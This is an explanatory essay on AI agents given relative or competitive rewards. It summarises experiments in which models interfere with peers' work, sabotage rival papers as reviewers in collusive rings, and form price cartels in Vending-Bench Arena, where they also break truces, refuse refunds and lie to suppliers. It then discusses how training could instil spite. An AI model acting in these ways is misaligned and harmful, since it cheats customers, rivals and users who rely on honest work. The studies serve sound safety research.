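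| Reward depends on | Interference on the list? | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own result | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Yes, with its effect | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Lead over peer | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lead over peer | Yes | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Lead over peer | Yes, with its effect | 18 | 52 | 48 |

Under a relative reward, the models interfered only when interference was listed as an option, and all three did so far more often when they knew its effect. When the option was listed and its effect was known, switching from the ordinary reward to the relative one raised the number of runs with interference from 9 out of 156 to 118. In 88% of these relative-reward cases, the agent mentioned the reward formula or its relative standing in its reasoning, and in about half it worked through the arithmetic. The 9 cases under the ordinary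 reward are harder to explain, because the agents gained nothing by interfering. They may have read a move listed with its benefits as a recommendation.

Kanchi put the agent under study behind its peer from the start, so the experiment can't show whether a leader would also have interfered. It also can't show how much an agent would give up to harm a peer. Agents that started behind did not finish their own work in any of the 1,247 runs, so they may have lost nothing by interfering, and any r above zero would then have been enough to favor it.

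Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never interfered in 100 runs, although 20 of those didn't list interference as an option. Their stated reasons for refusing were mostly that interference would be harmful or unfair, and less often that the peer's work wasn't theirs to touch. Each model had only 10 or 20 runs of each kind, so a small tendency to interfere could have gone unnoticed. Opus 5.5 may also have recognised that it was in a test.

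Kanchi also tried software that blocks any action outside an agent's assignment. In a second setting, where both agents had time to finish, two of the models caused their peers to miss 15 and 14 deadlines out of 40 without the block, and none with it. A few agents still tried to get ahead by exaggerating the urgency of their own work, which the block allowed. Kanchi therefore advises developers not to give agents relative objectives.

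### Debates with one winner

Rank can also do damage when agents have no way to touch each other's work. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Hunger Game Debate*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 discuss questions as a group. In some debates, the prompt added that the discussion was a zero-sum game with only one winner, and that the loser would be removed from the platform. Another model then rated every answer for boasting, alarmist language, personal attacks and flattery. The combined ratings give a score for "over-competition":

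| Task | Ordinary debate | One winner | One winner, with a fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Open research questions | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

The models competed most on tasks that no correct answer could settle. They mainly boasted and used alarmist language, and attacked each other less. Boasting harms a rival only by lowering its chance of winning, so their behavior is weak evidence of intent to harm. People who wanted answers lost the most, because accuracy on the factual questions fell from 24% to 20% and the factuality score of the persuasive essays fell from 0.50 to 0.26.

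The fair judge commented after each round on how correct, clear and original the proposals were. These comments reduced over-competition on every task and made the essays more factual, but accuracy on the factual questions fell from 20% to 10%. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge discouraged the guesses that hard searches require. A biased judge, who favoured certain debaters whatever they wrote, mostly prompted flattery. The models also competed less when they judged each other by voting for the worst proposal. But as debaters were eliminated, those remaining increasingly voted against rivals to save themselves.

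The prompt introduced a single winner, the words "zero-sum game" and the threat of removal at once, so we can't tell how much of the change was due to ranking. Kanchi's experiment is better evidence on that point because the task stayed the same while the reward changed.

### Reviewers who compete with authors

Large AI conferences ask authors to review each other's papers and accept only a fraction of them. A reviewer who gives a rival's paper a low score therefore slightly improves her own paper's chances. Oesterheld compares his two groups to the usual remedy, which is to ensure that nobody reviews a paper that competes with their own.

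In *When Reviews Gate Access*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated a conference without that protection. Fifty language-model agents wrote and reviewed papers for ten rounds, and the conference accepted the best-scoring 27% of papers in each round. A reviewer could report its honest score or a score two levels lower. An audit caught 1% of dishonest reviews, and a reviewer who was caught could not submit papers for two rounds.

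Agents based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sabotaged rivals at 12% of their opportunities, and agents based on Qwen3.7-Flash did so at 14%. A lone saboteur gains little by removing an accepted paper, because the open place may go to anyone. If 20 rejected papers are competing for the place and one of them is the saboteur's, it has a 5% chance of benefiting. A ring of five agents that share their successes, with one paper each among the 20, has a 25% chance.

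When Li and colleagues put some agents in rings of five, members sabotaged outsiders far more often, at 75% of opportunities for DeepSeek and 30% for Qwen. To find out how much of this was due to the shared goal, they told members to count only their own acceptances. The rates fell to 39% and 26%, still above the 12% and 15% for reviewers outside the rings. A program that calculated the best move from the same payoffs showed no such difference between members and other reviewers, so the incentive doesn't explain the remaining gap.

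Agents in an alliance went on giving allies' papers the top score about 95% of the time, even when only their own papers counted. Li and colleagues attribute this to language models' bias in favour of their own group, which resembles the way people destroy more of others' money when they act in groups. But the prompt still described the agents as members of an alliance, and they may have taken this as a hint about how to behave.

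The language models responded less to the incentives themselves. One rule let researchers submit more papers if their past scores were high, so a low score could also limit how many papers a rival could submit in later rounds. Under this rule, agents that calculated their best move in a larger simulation sabotaged 61% of the time, up from 10%. Among the language models without rings, DeepSeek's rate rose only from 12% to 20%, and Qwen's fell from 14% to 10%.

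### Vending machines scored on their own money

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has a model run a simulated vending machine business for a year and scores it on the money in its bank account at the end. In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other. An agent that cared only about its own balance there would have an r of zero. The contest still involves rank, because Andon Labs also reports who won each game. A Ukrainian news report, *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), describes the aim as making more money than the other models.

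The July 2026 games included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to a TechCrunch article quoted by Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that nobody sell them for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Opus sold no water the next day and then matched Sol's price. Sol then asked the simulated management to punish Opus.

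Sol didn't need to care about its standing to do this. Suppose 300 people a day buy from the cheapest machine and split evenly when prices are equal. At $2.15, each seller makes $65 a day. If Sol charges a cent less, it makes $192 that day and the others make nothing. Once everyone charges $2.14, each makes $64 a day. The rivals' losses are a side effect of Sol taking their customers, and an agent with an r of zero would do the same if it expected its rivals to take a day to respond.

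Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it also broke 11 truces, while Sol broke two and Kimi broke one. Opus still finished behind Sol. TechFeed gives final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus and $3,200 for Kimi. Opus averaged $11,182 when it ran a machine with no rivals.

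Giving sellers a relative reward would help customers, who benefit when sellers break an agreement to keep prices up. An agent with an r of 1 gains nothing from a cartel that enriches every member equally, whereas an agent with an r of zero has a reason to join. Scoring agents on their own money removes a motive for sabotage but leaves them a motive to fix prices.

It also leaves them free to cheat everyone else. Opus 5 paid customers just $8.54 in refunds across its six arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times in the September tests and never took part, but it still refused refunds and lied to suppliers. In one run without any competitors, it told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about 21% less than it really had. Refusing a refund leaves an agent with more money whether or not it has rivals. To protect customers,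 the designers would have to subtract unpaid refunds from the score or disqualify agents that cheat.

### How training could leave a taste for harm

In all these experiments, the incentives came from the prompt or the rules of the game, so developers could remove them by changing either. Training is more worrying because its effects can outlast the contest. Macé and colleagues, of the Center on Long-Term Risk, fear this could happen when developers keep the highest scorer in a group.

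Suppose a developer runs agents in pairs and keeps whichever scores higher. Two peaceful agents would get 10 points each. An agent that gives up 1 point to cut its partner's score by 3 wins 9 to 7, and the developer keeps it. The agent may have learned to harm others only when this helps it survive selection, or it may have learned to harm whoever it meets. Both habits produce the same behaviour during training, so selection can't distinguish them. After training, an agent with the second habit would keep harming others even when nobody was comparing scores.

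Macé and colleagues also worry about training on zero-sum games, where reducing the opponent's score reliably helps an agent do well. But selfish and spiteful agents make the same moves in a two-player zero-sum game, as in Stavrianos's constant-sum games, so this training doesn't determine r, and the agent's behaviour elsewhere depends on how it generalises from the game. Keeping the top scorer in a game where both players could gain seems more dangerous, because it removes agents that won't give up some of their own score to lower their opponent's.

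Spite could also arise without any ranking. An AI system that learns from human examples might copy people who retaliate even when they gain nothing by it. Agents that train together might learn to threaten endless retaliation against anyone who cheats. If the threat works, no agent has to carry it out, so training never corrects a punishment that is far too harsh. A spiteful agent may also do well because others give way to it, as with the firm that commits to beating its rival.

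There is little evidence that a relative reward leaves a lasting preference in an AI system. Kanchi, Ma and Li and their colleagues prompted models to compete but did not train them to. Kanchi's agents almost never interfered when the reward depended only on their own results, which suggests that the relative reward motivated the interference. After the debates, Ma and colleagues gave the four models a questionnaire twice, once telling them they had won and once telling them they had lost. As losers, all four praised the other debaters more than 90% of the time. As winners, three did the same, while Gemini 2.5 Pro criticised them 60% of the time. The answers show little sign of resentment, though questionnaires are weak evidence of what a model would do.

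Human revenge is an indirect example of a useful behavior becoming a goal in itself, if the urge evolved because it deterred attacks. Macé and colleagues cite a review which found that people retaliate even when doing so can't deter anyone, such as against a stranger they will never meet again. But evolution had far longer to produce that urge than developers spend training a model, and human minds are very different from AI models.

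Developers could test the idea by training two copies of a model on the same game, rewarding one for its own points and the other for its lead. They could then give both copies choices in which they are always ahead and can give up points to widen their lead, with no reward for doing so. If only the copy trained on its lead kept giving up points, training would have given it a preference for a larger lead that persisted without the reward.

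### Remedies in training, and reasons to doubt them

Macé and colleagues suggest selecting agents on absolute performance and giving them some reward for benefiting others, which amounts to training with a negative r. Developers could also search for situations that provoke spite and penalise it there, filter vengeful examples out of the training data, and replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills. They would make an exception for safety methods that depend on competition, such as having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question.

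Oesterheld's two groups might also work in training. If the agent that finished 9 to 7 had to compete for survival with agents it never played, it would lose to peaceful ones that scored 10. This wouldn't help in a zero-sum game, where an agent can score only at its opponent's expense.

Macé and colleagues are not confident that any of this would work on an AI system whose training had otherwise failed to give it the intended goals. If habits formed early in training determine a system's final goals, developers must predict which habits a training method will produce and what goals those habits will become. If early habits don't matter, a system might learn to behave well in training while having other goals, and changing the reward would then do little to change them.

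Developers also need to tell spite from justified punishment. An agent that never retaliates is easy to exploit, so they may want it to punish cheats, but only as much as deterrence requires. If a test counted every punishment that lowers the agent's own payoff as spite, training on that test would discourage the agent from punishing cheats.

Reducing spite could backfire, because rivals might offer worse deals to an AI system they knew was unwilling to fight. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, partly because rivals will often be unable to tell how spiteful a system is.
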